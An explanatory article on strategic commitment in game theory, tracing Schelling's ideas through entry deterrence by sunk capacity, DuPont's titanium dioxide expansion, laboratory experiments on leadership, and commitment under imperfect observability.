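# Commitment in Strategic Situations since Schelling

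## What Schelling meant by commitment

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a commitment is a visible, hard-to-reverse restriction that players place on their own later choices or information to influence someone else. For example, if a general burns the bridges behind the army, the soldiers can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to expect a fight to the end. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained why such a loss of freedom can be an advantage, and he developed the argument further in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann.

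Colleagues credited Schelling with inventing the concept of commitment, but he said the Greek commander Xenophon had the idea some 2,400 years earlier. Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, repeats his example: with Persians in pursuit, Xenophon welcomed the impassable ravine behind his army because his soldiers would see that only victory could save them. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan, where he saw commitment used in practice. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, concludes that foreign-aid bargaining among allies shaped Schelling's 1956 essay more than the struggle with the Soviet Union did. Schelling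 applied the idea to nuclear strategy after his first summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, in 1957.

### The game theory behind the idea

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each combination of strategies. Myerson (2009) gives a small example in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. Two people stand near a valuable object, and each decides whether to claim it or defer, without seeing the other's choice. The object is worth 99, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

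| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 claims | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| Player 1 defers | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has two obvious ones, in which one player claims and the other defers. A third uses mixed strategies, in which players choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each player claims 99% of the time, a player who claims has a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 99. This averages zero, the same as deferring, so neither player can do better by changing strategy, even though they nearly always fight.

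Now suppose that player 1 gives up the ability to defer before player 2 decides, and that player 2 sees this. Player 2 then gets −1 by claiming and 0 by deferring, so player 2 defers. Player 1 is the leader and player 2 the follower. The value of commitment is the leader's equilibrium payoff with the commitment minus the leader's payoff when both players choose at the same time. It is 99 if the two would otherwise have randomised, and 0 if player 2 would have deferred anyway. If both commit to claiming, they reach an impasse and each loses 1.

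Games in which players move in turn need a stricter test than Nash's. In one of Schelling's examples, one player, Column, chooses I or II, and then the other, Row, answers with i or ii. If Column picks I and Row answers i, Column gets 2 and Row gets 1; if Row answers ii, both get 0. If Column picks II and Row answers i, Column gets 1 and Row gets the outcome Row likes best. Suppose Row plans to answer I with ii. If Column believes this, Column picks II, and neither player can gain by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But Row's plan is a bluff, because once Column had picked I, Row would rather answer i and get 1 than answer ii and get 0.

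A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players would still choose every planned response if the time came to make it. Row's plan fails that test. A threat or promise is credible if its maker would want, or be forced, to carry it out when the time came. Commitment is a way to make a threat or promise credible when it otherwise would not be. The maker openly changes, in advance, what will be possible or attractive later.

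### The house and the $5,000 bet

Schelling's best-known illustration is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, but knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer can't persuade the seller just by claiming that $16,000 is the limit. Schelling's answer was for the buyer to make the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near work, moving the business elsewhere would do this, but it would also make the house worth less to the buyer. A better way is to make an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house, and to show the seller the contract.

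With the bet in place, the buyer comes out $4,000 ahead at $16,000. At $16,500 the buyer gains $3,500 on the house but loses $5,000 on the bet, which is worse than walking away, and any higher price is worse still. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and will take the money unless spite leads to a refusal. The buyer never loses the bet, but its size matters, because a $3,000 bet would only have lowered the buyer's limit to $17,000.

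Schelling himself noticed a weakness in this arrangement. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if they refuse. The third party does better by accepting, and the buyer's limit then returns to $20,000. Such a contract shifts the bargaining to the third party, so it binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has their own reasons not to give way. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much. In a footnote, he also imagined firms that would specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

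Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. The first person to attach them to an offer wins the bargain, but if both sides say them at once with different prices, there is no sale. Real societies have no such formula. To Schelling, it was mainly an empirical question about institutions who can commit, by what means, and how sure they can be that the other side will understand. Theory alone does not settle this.

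### A cut in one's own payoffs

Schelling's 1956 essay described commitment as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. By 1960 he had a definition that fits a payoff table. In making a commitment, a threat or a promise, a player "selectively reduces — visibly and irreversibly — some of his own payoffs". Daniel Ellsberg, who was also working on strategy at the time, reached the same formulation independently. Binding oneself to a course of action attaches a penalty to every other course, and the table shows this as lower payoffs for the player in the cells where he departs from the commitment.

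Schelling worked this through on the following game, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Column moves first and anticipates Row's reply. If Column plays I, Row prefers 2 to 0 and plays i, which gives Column 5. If Column plays II, Row prefers 5 to 1 and plays ii, which gives Column 2. So Column plays I and gets 5, while Row gets 2.

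Suppose that before Column moves, Row subtracts 5 from both of Row's own payoffs in the top row.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | −3, 5 | −4, 0 |
| Row plays ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Row will now play ii whatever Column does. Column therefore plays II, which gives it 2 rather than the 1 it would get from I, and Row ends with 5. Row has gained 3 and Column has lost 3, although Row only lowered its own payoffs in two cells and raised none. Since play never reaches the top row, Row never incurs the penalty, and any penalty above 2 would have been enough to make ii the better reply to I. It also matters which row is cut, because if Row had subtracted 5 from the bottom row instead, Column would have played I and Row would have stayed at 2.

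Someone else can restrict a party's options just as effectively as the party itself can. Article 26 of the peace treaty with Japan gave the United States certain claims if Japan later granted another power more favourable territorial terms. In 1956, with the Soviet Union reportedly pressing Japan for territory, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, pointedly described the article at a press conference. Schelling thought Dulles did this to stiffen Japan's resistance by making it clear that a concession to Moscow would also expose Japan to American claims.

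### Threats, promises and warnings

An ordinary, unconditional commitment fixes an action, as when Row in the table above commits to playing ii, and this amounts to moving first. With a threat, the other player moves first, and the threatener commits to responding to a move he dislikes in a way that both would rather avoid. A householder who tells a trespasser to leave or he will call the police is giving a warning, in Schelling's usage, because he would call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, which he would rather not do, he is making a threat, and he needs some means of commitment before the trespasser has reason to believe him. A warning may also be disbelieved, but then the householder only has to prove that he is telling the truth about his incentives.

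A promise is a commitment to respond in a way the other player welcomes. Schelling's example from 1956 is a corporation's legal right to be sued. Although no company wants a lawsuit, one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. The recipient of a promise can also release the other player from it, as when a lender forgives a debt, whereas a threat loses its force if its target can cancel it.

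Threats and promises often work only in combination. In one of the 1960 games, Column gets 5 if left alone, and Row threatens to reduce this to 1 unless Column complies. The threat alone is not enough, because if Column complies, Row's best move leaves Column with 0. The threat works only if Row also promises not to make that move, which raises Column's payoff for complying to 4. Schelling compared this with the hunt for spies, who will not come forward under relentless pursuit unless the authorities also offer immunity.

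Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, provided the threatener can become bound to do so. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their standard textbook of 1957, thought that a plausible threat had to hurt its target more. Schelling used the game in which Row plans to answer I with ii. If Column believes that Row is bound to that answer, Column compares 0 with 1 and gives way, regardless of Row's own loss. Schelling drew a second version in which Row stands to lose far more, with the same result. Similarly, the driver of a new car can threaten to smash an old one with it.

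He made the point again with a larger game in which both players would like to threaten, and each must make the threat believable by accepting a penalty for backing down. Column needs a penalty of at least 4, and Row needs at least 3. If the largest penalty available is between 3 and 4, only Row can make a credible threat, even though carrying it out would hurt Row more than Column. Column's threat would not be believed, although carrying it out would hurt Column less than Row.

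Schelling did allow one exception. If the other side may err or ignore the threat, the threatener has to consider what it would lose by carrying it out, and relative damage starts to matter. In *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described a related result, in which a country unsure whether its rival would prefer war anyway often does best by threatening only a chance of retaliation, just large enough to deter a rival that wants peace.

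### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment has to be hard to undo, because the other side will expect a player who can easily back down to do so. The other side also has to know about the commitment and believe it, and Schelling insisted that this takes more than words. For example, one cannot prove over the telephone that a cheque bears a real signature. A player who has made a binding commitment therefore wants the other side to know the truth, whereas a player in a game of pure conflict, such as poker, wants to keep their strategy secret.

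The commitment must also come before the other side's, because a threat cannot deter someone who is already bound or has already acted. Schelling noticed that police forces exploited this by issuing numbered traffic tickets that could not be erased. Once an officer had written down the licence number, the driver's threats could not change the outcome, so the officer wrote it down before speaking to the driver. The terms must be precise too. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to forget it, so any loophole the target can see in advance is a reason to doubt it.

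The devices themselves fall into a few families in the 1960 book:

- Remove the option of backing down, as a driver does by going too fast to stop.
- Pass the final decision to someone with different incentives, such as an insurance company, or a guard who enjoys punishing.
- Make backing down more costly, for instance by arranging to look like a public coward.

The earlier essay says more about how negotiators manage the last of these. They pledge their reputation in public or tie a demand to a principle, since a union can stand firm on "cost-of-living increases" more convincingly than on $2.07½ an hour. A party with many other negotiations under way can say that a concession here would spoil all of them. Negotiators can also divide a threat too large to be believed into small ones. A donor who threatens to trim aid a little for each small misuse is more believable than one who threatens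 to end it altogether. Schelling observed that union officials often stirred up their members before wage talks until the officials could no longer settle for less without losing their posts. He cautioned that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. His examples show that the logic is plausible but don't measure how often it works.

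Reputation can lead people to keep their promises without an outside enforcer. Myerson gives an example in which two people meet twice. In the first meeting each gets 30 if both are friendly, but one who turns aggressive against a friendly partner gets 50. In the second they play a different game with two pure equilibria, a good one worth 50 to each and a bad one worth 20. Both plan to play the good equilibrium if the first meeting went well and the bad one otherwise. Turning aggressive then gains 20 in the first meeting but loses 30 in the second, so both stay friendly. The punishment is credible because, once both expect the bad equilibrium, neither gains by departing from it. If the second meeting merely repeated the first, where mutual aggression is the only equilibrium, neither could credibly promise to be friendly at the end, so both would be aggressive from the start.

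### What the book did to game theory

Game theorists in the 1950s worked mostly on cooperative games, which start from what groups could achieve if their members made binding agreements, and so assume away the problem of commitment. John Nash had defined his equilibrium at the start of the decade, but it was not yet the standard tool. Myerson gives *The Strategy of Conflict* much of the credit for changing that. John Harsanyi first showed interest in print in noncooperative games, in which players have only the commitments they can make for themselves, when he answered a criticism by Schelling in a 1961 footnote. Reinhard Selten ended a 1964 paper on cooperative games by noting that Schelling had raised questions about threats and promises which that approach left out, and a year later he published the idea of subgame perfection. Harsanyi and Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash,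 later wrote that Schelling was the first to point out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

The book also showed that the existing tools left out timing and communication, which Schelling wanted to study. He had rewritten his game with the payoff cut as one large table, with 12 complete plans for Row and 8 for Column. Striking out inferior plans gave him the same answer, 5 for Row and 2 for Column, but the table no longer showed who moved when or who could tell whom what. Theorists spent much of the next two decades building equilibrium concepts that keep track of timing and information.

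Schelling stood somewhat apart from mathematical game theory. According to the economist Esther-Mirjam Sent, the game theorist Martin Shubik criticized him for not understanding the field's central theorems well enough, while Avinash Dixit defended his work as logically rigorous, though it contained little visible mathematics. In his 1980 preface, Schelling regretted that most game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier instead of turning to applications. By then, economists were taking up the idea of commitment. In the late 1970s, Dixit and Michael Spence, a former student of Schelling's, used it to explain why a firm might build a larger or costlier plant than it seemed to need. Money already spent on the plant could make rivals hold back.

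## DuPont's titanium dioxide plants and commitment by sunk investment

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. In 1972 the American chemical company DuPont decided to supply nearly all the growth in US demand for it, and the largest project in the plan became a new plant at De Lisle, Mississippi. A plant can work as a commitment device because much of its cost is sunk, meaning the owner cannot get the money back by closing it. The owner will ignore that cost when later deciding how much to produce, and rivals who see the plant being built have to take this into account.

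### DuPont's plan and its rivals

The plan became public through an antitrust case that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in 1978. The final decision, FTC (1980), draws on DuPont's internal planning papers. Until the late 1960s, all the producers had similar costs. Some treated low-grade ore with sulfuric acid, and others treated rutile, a purer ore, with chlorine. Only DuPont could run the chlorine process commercially on ilmenite, a cheap low-grade ore. Around 1970, a world shortage sharply raised the price of rutile, and new pollution rules raised the cost of the acid process, which left about three and a half tons of waste for every ton of pigment. DuPont could then make a pound of pigment for about 16 cents, compared with 21 cents for its competitors.

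In 1972, a DuPont task force forecast that US demand for titanium dioxide would grow from 713,000 tons in 1971 to between 1 and 1.1 million in 1980. It thought DuPont could capture all of this growth and raise its market share from 30% to 56% by 1980, and perhaps to 65% by 1985. The company enlarged its existing plants, planned a new one and kept refusing to license its process. It meant to set prices high enough to pay for the expansion, but by 1975 its planners were also writing that prices should stay low enough not to tempt competitors to expand.

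The plan ran into trouble that year because a recession had cut demand and the acid plants that DuPont had expected to close were still running. Its pigments department compared going ahead at De Lisle with a more modest plan that put off any new plant until 1985. The lecture slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* give the forecasts. Under the modest plan, the department expected rivals to add 160,000 tons of capacity by 1981 and DuPont to take in $14 million by 1984, after discounting later years. If De Lisle opened in 1978 or 1979, it expected rivals to add only 50,000 to 110,000 tons and DuPont to take in $53 million to $73 million.

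DuPont's executive committee went ahead. By late 1977 the company had spent $142 million on the De Lisle plant and demand was still weak, but the pigments department urged finishing it even though it might then stand idle for a year. DuPont had also committed itself by announcing the plant to customers in 1974. Its planners warned that if it cancelled, it would gain "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise", and customers would turn to it last.

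Spare capacity also gave DuPont power over prices. When a competitor, Kerr-McGee, raised its price in June 1972, DuPont declined to follow. The increase held because the industry was short of pigment and DuPont had no spare capacity. In January 1975, when demand was weak, DuPont again refused to follow a competitor's increase, and all the competitors withdrew theirs.

Between 1972 and 1977 DuPont's share rose from about 30% to 42%, while no competitor added new capacity. Total demand was no higher in 1977 than in 1972, so DuPont's gains came at its rivals' expense. But DuPont fell short of its own targets and indefinitely postponed a second production line at De Lisle. By 1983 it owned 57% of American capacity, and NL Industries, which had opened the country's first plant in 1918, no longer made the pigment in the United States.

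The commissioners dismissed the case in October 1980. They reasoned that DuPont was the lowest-cost producer, that De Lisle was of an efficient size and no larger than forecast demand justified, and that nobody had accused the company of pricing below cost. The decision left open how far DuPont had built the plant to keep rivals from expanding and how far to use its lower costs.

The economist Ghemawat examined the case in *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (1984), and the slides reproduce one of his tests. DuPont expected the new plant to lower prices at first but raise them by about 3% in the long run, because fewer rivals would have expanded. Ghemawat recalculated the project's value without that later gain. The plant was then worth more than the modest plan only if DuPont discounted future money at less than 13.2% a year. With the gain, it was worth more at any rate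 up to 19.6%. If DuPont's rate lay between these two figures, the expected price rise made the plant the better choice. The slides treat this as almost certain, but their only evidence is the 7.3% to 8.8% yield on top-rated corporate bonds. A risky plant has to earn more than a safe bond, and the conclusion depends on how much more.

Ghemawat also offered a reason why the biggest producer would be the one to build. In a constructed example, customers will buy 10 units at any price up to a ceiling, and two producers have capacities of 7 and 4. The larger can always let the smaller sell out and charge the ceiling price for the remaining 6 units. If the smaller firm adds a unit of capacity, only 5 remain, so building first is worth one unit's revenue to the larger firm. By Ghemawat's formulas, building first is worth only about 0.57 of a unit's revenue to the smaller firm, because its extra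 sales would come with harder price-cutting.

Rosenbaum's *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing* uses the industry's market and cost data to argue that DuPont could have expanded enough to keep the price too low for its rivals to expand profitably. But the FTC thought that weak demand had probably pushed prices below that level anyway after 1975.

### Why the capacity has to be worth using

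Michael Spence set out the general idea in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977). An incumbent, the firm already in the market, holds more capacity than it needs. If another firm enters, the incumbent can expand output and cut its price, and a firm that foresees this stays out.

Avinash Dixit corrected the argument in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) by asking whether the incumbent would still want to expand once the entrant had arrived. If it would rather make room, its threat to use its spare capacity is a bluff, like Row's plan in Schelling's game. Dixit therefore required the threat to be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would choose to use it after entry.

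In a hypothetical market, the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit costs 20 for capacity and 20 for production, and an entrant also pays 200 to enter. If a rival sells q units and each additional unit costs a firm c, the firm maximizes its profit by selling (100 − c − q)/2 units.

Suppose first that neither firm can commit. Each unit costs either firm 40, so each firm does best to sell half of 60 − q, where q is the other firm's output. Both sell 20 units at a price of 60. Each earns 20 per unit, or 400, and the entrant keeps 200 after paying to enter.

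Suppose the incumbent has already paid for 32 units of capacity, cannot recover the money, and has let the entrant see this. If the entrant expects the incumbent to sell 32 units, it would sell 14 itself, at a price of 54. It would earn 14 × 14 = 196, which is 4 less than the cost of entering.

The entrant still has to judge whether the incumbent would really sell so much. With the capacity paid for, another unit costs the incumbent only 20. Against an entrant selling 14, it would like to sell half of 100 − 20 − 14, which is 33. That is more than its capacity of 32, so it would run the plant at full capacity. The threat is credible, and the entrant stays out. The incumbent then sells its 32 units at 68 and earns 28 on each, or 896 in total.

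| | Incumbent sells | Entrant sells | Price | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 200 |
| 32 units sunk, rival enters | 32 | 14 | 54 | 448 | −4 |
| 32 units sunk, rival stays out | 32 | 0 | 68 | 896 | 0 |

Commitment is worth 496 to the incumbent, and the entrant loses the 200 it would have earned. Customers pay 68 instead of 60 and buy 8 fewer units, so their consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 288. These changes add up to a gain of 8, because nobody spends 200 on entering. Almost all of the incumbent's gain comes from its customers and its would-be rival.

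The same 32 units do not deter entry if the incumbent can still avoid their cost. Suppose it could return unused capacity for a full refund. Every unit it sold would then cost it 40 again, since selling the unit means giving up the refund. Against an entrant selling 14, it would want to sell only 23. The entrant can work this out, so it expects each firm to sell 20 units, enters, and earns 200. Leased machines or a plant that another industry would buy at full price make a poor commitment for this reason.

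Sunk cost also has limits as a deterrent. If entry cost 150 instead of 200, an incumbent would have to sell 36 units to make it unprofitable. But if an entrant responded by selling 12 units, the incumbent would want to sell only 34. The incumbent would end up selling about 33 units and the entrant about 13, and the entrant would earn about 178, enough to cover its entry cost. Building more plant would not help, because the incumbent would leave it idle. Dixit differs here from Spence, who would have counted the idle plant as a deterrent.

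Dixit's version also makes deterrence hard to detect. In this market, an incumbent with no potential rivals would build 30 units and earn 900, while a deterring incumbent builds 32, uses all of them and charges well above cost. The commissioners in the DuPont case set Spence's theory aside partly because DuPont had not built excess capacity. In Dixit's model a deterring firm need not hold any, so the lack of excess capacity does not show whether DuPont was deterring rivals. DuPont's cost advantage of 5 cents a pound would have given it a reason to grow even if it was not trying to deter anyone.

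An entrant can also commit by sinking investment. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by shutting down, such as the cost of keeping a plant open. With these costs, there may be more than one equilibrium after entry, including one in which the incumbent leaves. An entrant would lose money by sinking it into a large plant unless it expected the incumbent to leave, so the incumbent should conclude from such an investment that the entrant intends to take the whole market. To avoid being driven out, the incumbent typically has to hold less capacity than in Dixit's model, and the higher the avoidable costs, the less it can hold.

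### When to look tough and when to look soft

In the constructed market, the more one firm sells, the less the other wants to sell. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), called such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that a more aggressive move by one side makes the other less aggressive. If it makes the other more aggressive, the choices are strategic complements. Quantities are usually substitutes. Prices are usually complements, because a firm whose rival cuts its price generally does best to cut its own.

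This changes what a leader should commit to. In a second constructed market, firms A and B sell similar products and have no costs. Each firm's unit sales equal 20 minus its own price plus the other's price, so its best price is half the sum of 20 and the other's price. The table shows what happens when the firms set prices at the same time and when A commits to a price first.

| | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
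|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| A commits to a high price | 30 | 25 | 450 | 625 |
| A commits to a low price | 10 | 15 | 250 | 225 |

If firm A sets a low price, firm B cuts its price too, and both lose. If A sets a high price, B can raise its price and both gain, but B gains more because it can charge a little less than A and take some of A's customers. The follower does better than the leader, which economists call a second-mover advantage. A prefers leading to having both firms choose at once, but it would most like B to lead.

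Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984) distinguishes investments that make a firm tough from those that make it soft. An investment that makes a firm tough, such as a sunk plant, lowers a rival's profit once the two compete. Advertising can make an incumbent soft, because once it has many loyal customers, it may prefer to keep charging them a high price rather than fight a newcomer for the rest.

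An incumbent that wants to keep a rival out should look tough, whether they would compete on quantity or price, because only the rival's profit matters. If B had to pay 300 to enter the second market, it would enter if it expected both firms to charge 20, but not if A were bound to charge 10. If keeping the rival out is impossible or too expensive, the incumbent has to consider how the rival will react. If they will compete on quantity, the incumbent should still look tough, so that the rival produces less. If they will compete on price, it should look harmless, either by building a smaller plant or by winning enough loyal customers that it has little reason to start a price war. Fudenberg and Tirole called the small plant the puppy-dog ploy and the loyal customers the fat-cat effect. An owner can also make a firm look tough or soft by how it pays its managers.

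Although chemical producers such as DuPont quote prices, their long-run rivalry over plants works much like rivalry over quantities. A producer cannot sell more than its plants can make, and when a rival adds a plant, it leaves less of the market for the others. A large plant therefore leads rivals to build less.

### Chemicals, airlines and casinos

One successful plant shows that the strategy can be worth considering, but it is little evidence of how often firms use it. Marvin Lieberman, in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), studied 38 chemical products and found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to keep others out. Chemical companies also hold spare capacity because demand fluctuates and plants come in large units. Lieberman's result is strong evidence against Spence's version of the theory, but weaker evidence about Dixit's, in which the deterring firm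 has no idle plant.

In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used the growth of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, to observe the threat of entry separately from entry itself. Once Southwest operates at the airports on both ends of a route, it becomes much more likely to start flying the route. Goolsbee and Syverson found that airlines already on such a route cut their fares significantly before Southwest started flying it, and that these early cuts accounted for over half of Southwest's total effect on its competitors' fares.

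They found mixed evidence on whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing for its entry. A low fare is a weak commitment because an airline can raise it the next day. But it can have a lasting effect if it wins customers who stay loyal or earns the airline a reputation for toughness.

Casinos come closer to the case of a sunk plant. J. Anthony Cookson's *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (2018) uses plans for new American casinos to identify potential entrants before they opened. It finds that incumbents expanded their physical capacity when a casino was planned nearby, and concludes that they did so to deter entry. The result may differ from Lieberman's as much because of the data as because of the industries. Cookson could observe the threat each incumbent faced, whereas a study of excess capacity has to infer the threat from the size of the plant.

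### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can show what a follower would have done if the leader had chosen differently, which field studies cannot easily do. In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) paired students to act as two firms in a market much like the first constructed one. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6. If both firms choose at once, the equilibrium is 8 units each and a profit of 64 each. If one firm commits to its quantity first, it should sell 12 and earn 72, while the other sells 6 and earns 36. This arrangement is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

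In an earlier experiment with the same market, the three researchers had assigned the roles of leader and follower. Leaders sold 10.2 units on average, short of the predicted 12. When a leader sold more than 7, followers sold on average over one unit more than the amount that would have maximized their profit. Total output averaged 18.5 units, compared with 16.1 when both firms chose at the same time, so customers benefited from having a leader, but leaders gained less than the theory predicts.

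In the 1999 experiment, each firm could instead commit early or wait and see what the other had done. In the three sessions that allowed a wide range of outputs, 30 students played up to 30 rounds each, with new partners drawn at random. They committed early in 543 of 890 decisions (61%), but chose the leader's output of 12 in only 53 of those (9.8%). They chose 8 and 10 most often, and over time they moved towards the cooperative outputs of 6 and 7.

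The followers' behaviour explains why. In theory, a follower should sell half a unit less for each extra unit the leader sells. A line fitted to the followers' actual choices sloped slightly upwards, at 6.98 units plus 0.154 for each unit the leader sold. On that line, a follower facing a leader who sells 12 would sell almost 9 instead of 6, which would cut the follower's profit from 36 to about 28 and the leader's from 72 to about 38. Followers gave up some money to make the leader lose much more. When leaders held back, followers rewarded them by selling less than the profit-maximising amount.

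Later experiments tested whether Stackelberg leaders were rare because two identical firms had no way to agree on who should lead. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave the two firms different costs, and a Stackelberg leader still rarely emerged. Santos-Pinto (2008) showed that a dislike of unequal payoffs could explain both the punishment and the reluctance to lead. The students played for small sums against strangers, whereas a company's managers answer to owners who may care less about fairness. Still, the experiments show that a visible, irreversible and perfectly understood commitment can fail because the other side would rather lose money punishing it than give way. The followers also saw the leader's exact output, which real competitors seldom see.

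Price competition should suit commitment better, because a leader who raises its price helps the follower too. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) tested this with 144 participants in markets where one firm had a cost of 2 per unit and the other 8, and either could set its price early or wait. When partners changed each round, both firms waited in 61% of cases and the low-cost firm led in only 23%. With fixed partners, both waited in 43% of cases and the low-cost firm led in 44%. Followers set prices close to their most profitable responses, so leaders had little reason to fear punishment. But waiting let a firm see its rival's price before choosing its own, and leading earned only slightly more than choosing at the same time.

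Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, extended the question beyond markets to contests in which three players spend money to win a prize and each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Firms competing for a patent face a similar problem. The experiment had 333 participants and four versions, each with a different order of moves and a prize of 240 points. In the version where the players moved one after another, with 81 participants, theory predicts investments of 86 by the first mover, 63 by the second and 40 by the third. In the last five rounds, they invested about 60, 53 and 69. Third movers matched or exceeded the investments they saw, and first movers learned to invest less. Theory also predicts higher total spending when players take turns (189) than when all three choose at once (160). Over the whole experiment, taking turns instead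 led to lower spending, 206 compared with 255.

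## Commitments that are hard to see and players who refuse to look

Firms usually rely on announcements, rumours and estimates of what a rival is building, and some of these are wrong. Economists' models of commitment had long assumed that the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped this assumption and found that even a slight chance of error in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

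### Why a small error matters so much

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game modelled on Bagwell's example. The leader and the follower each choose S or C. The payoffs resemble those of two firms choosing how much to sell, and are given in German marks with the leader's first. S stands for Stackelberg, the outcome when one firm commits first, and C for Cournot, the outcome when both choose at once.

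| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best to match the leader. The leader earns 1.60 more from C than from S whatever the follower does. So if both choose at once, the leader plays C, the follower matches, and the leader gets 3.20.

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader can play S, count on the follower to match it, and earn 4.80, compared with 3.20 from playing C. Commitment raises the leader's payoff by 1.60 and lowers the follower's by 2.40.

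Now suppose that the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, which is wrong 1% of the time, and that the leader always plays S and the follower knows this. When the signal shows C, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong and plays S anyway. But if the leader expects the follower to play S whatever the signal shows, the leader can switch to C and get 6.40, so this is not an equilibrium.

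If the leader always plays C, the follower again ignores the signal and plays C. Switching to S would bring the leader 1.60 instead of 3.20. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those without randomising, and the leader gets the same 3.20 as when nobody can commit. An error rate of one in a million would have the same effect as the 1% rate. A secret contract with an agent raises a similar difficulty, because the other side cannot tell what the agent has orders to do.

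### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

The argument relies on the follower being certain of the leader's move before the signal arrives. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion holds only for pure strategies. If the leader randomises a little, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal, and there is an equilibrium close to the leader's best outcome.

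Its probabilities follow from two conditions. Let *e* be the chance that the signal is wrong and *p* the chance that the leader plays S. Matching the leader gains the follower 1.60 in either row of the table (2.40 against 0.80, or 4.80 against 3.20), so the follower plays whichever move the leader seems more likely to have played. The follower sees C either because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, with probability *p* × *e*, or because the leader played C and the signal was right, with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*). These are equal when *p* = 1 − *e*, so a leader who plays C exactly as often as the signal errs leaves the follower indifferent between the two moves after seeing C. After seeing S, the follower still has good reason to play S.

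The second condition makes the leader willing to randomise. Playing C always adds 1.60 to the leader's payoff, while getting the follower to play S instead of C adds 3.20. The leader is therefore indifferent if playing S raises the chance that the follower plays S by one half. Let *y* be the chance that the follower plays S after the signal C. The follower then plays S with probability (1 − *e*) + *ey* if the leader plays S, and *e* + (1 − *e*)*y* if the leader plays C. The difference is (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *y*), and setting it equal to one half gives *y* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

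| Signal error | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal C | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.78 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.60 |

As the signal's error rate shrinks, the leader's payoff approaches the full 4.80. If the signal is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the equilibrium disappears, because even a follower who always acts on the signal would not make S worthwhile for the leader.

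A second mixed equilibrium lies close to Bagwell's outcome. The leader plays S only as often as the signal errs and earns 3.40 when the error is 10%. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore also needed a reason to expect the first mixed equilibrium, which favours the leader. They combined two existing theories of how rational players choose among equilibria, and the combination selected it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to any number of leaders and followers. They found that, except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game with perfect observation survives small errors in observation.

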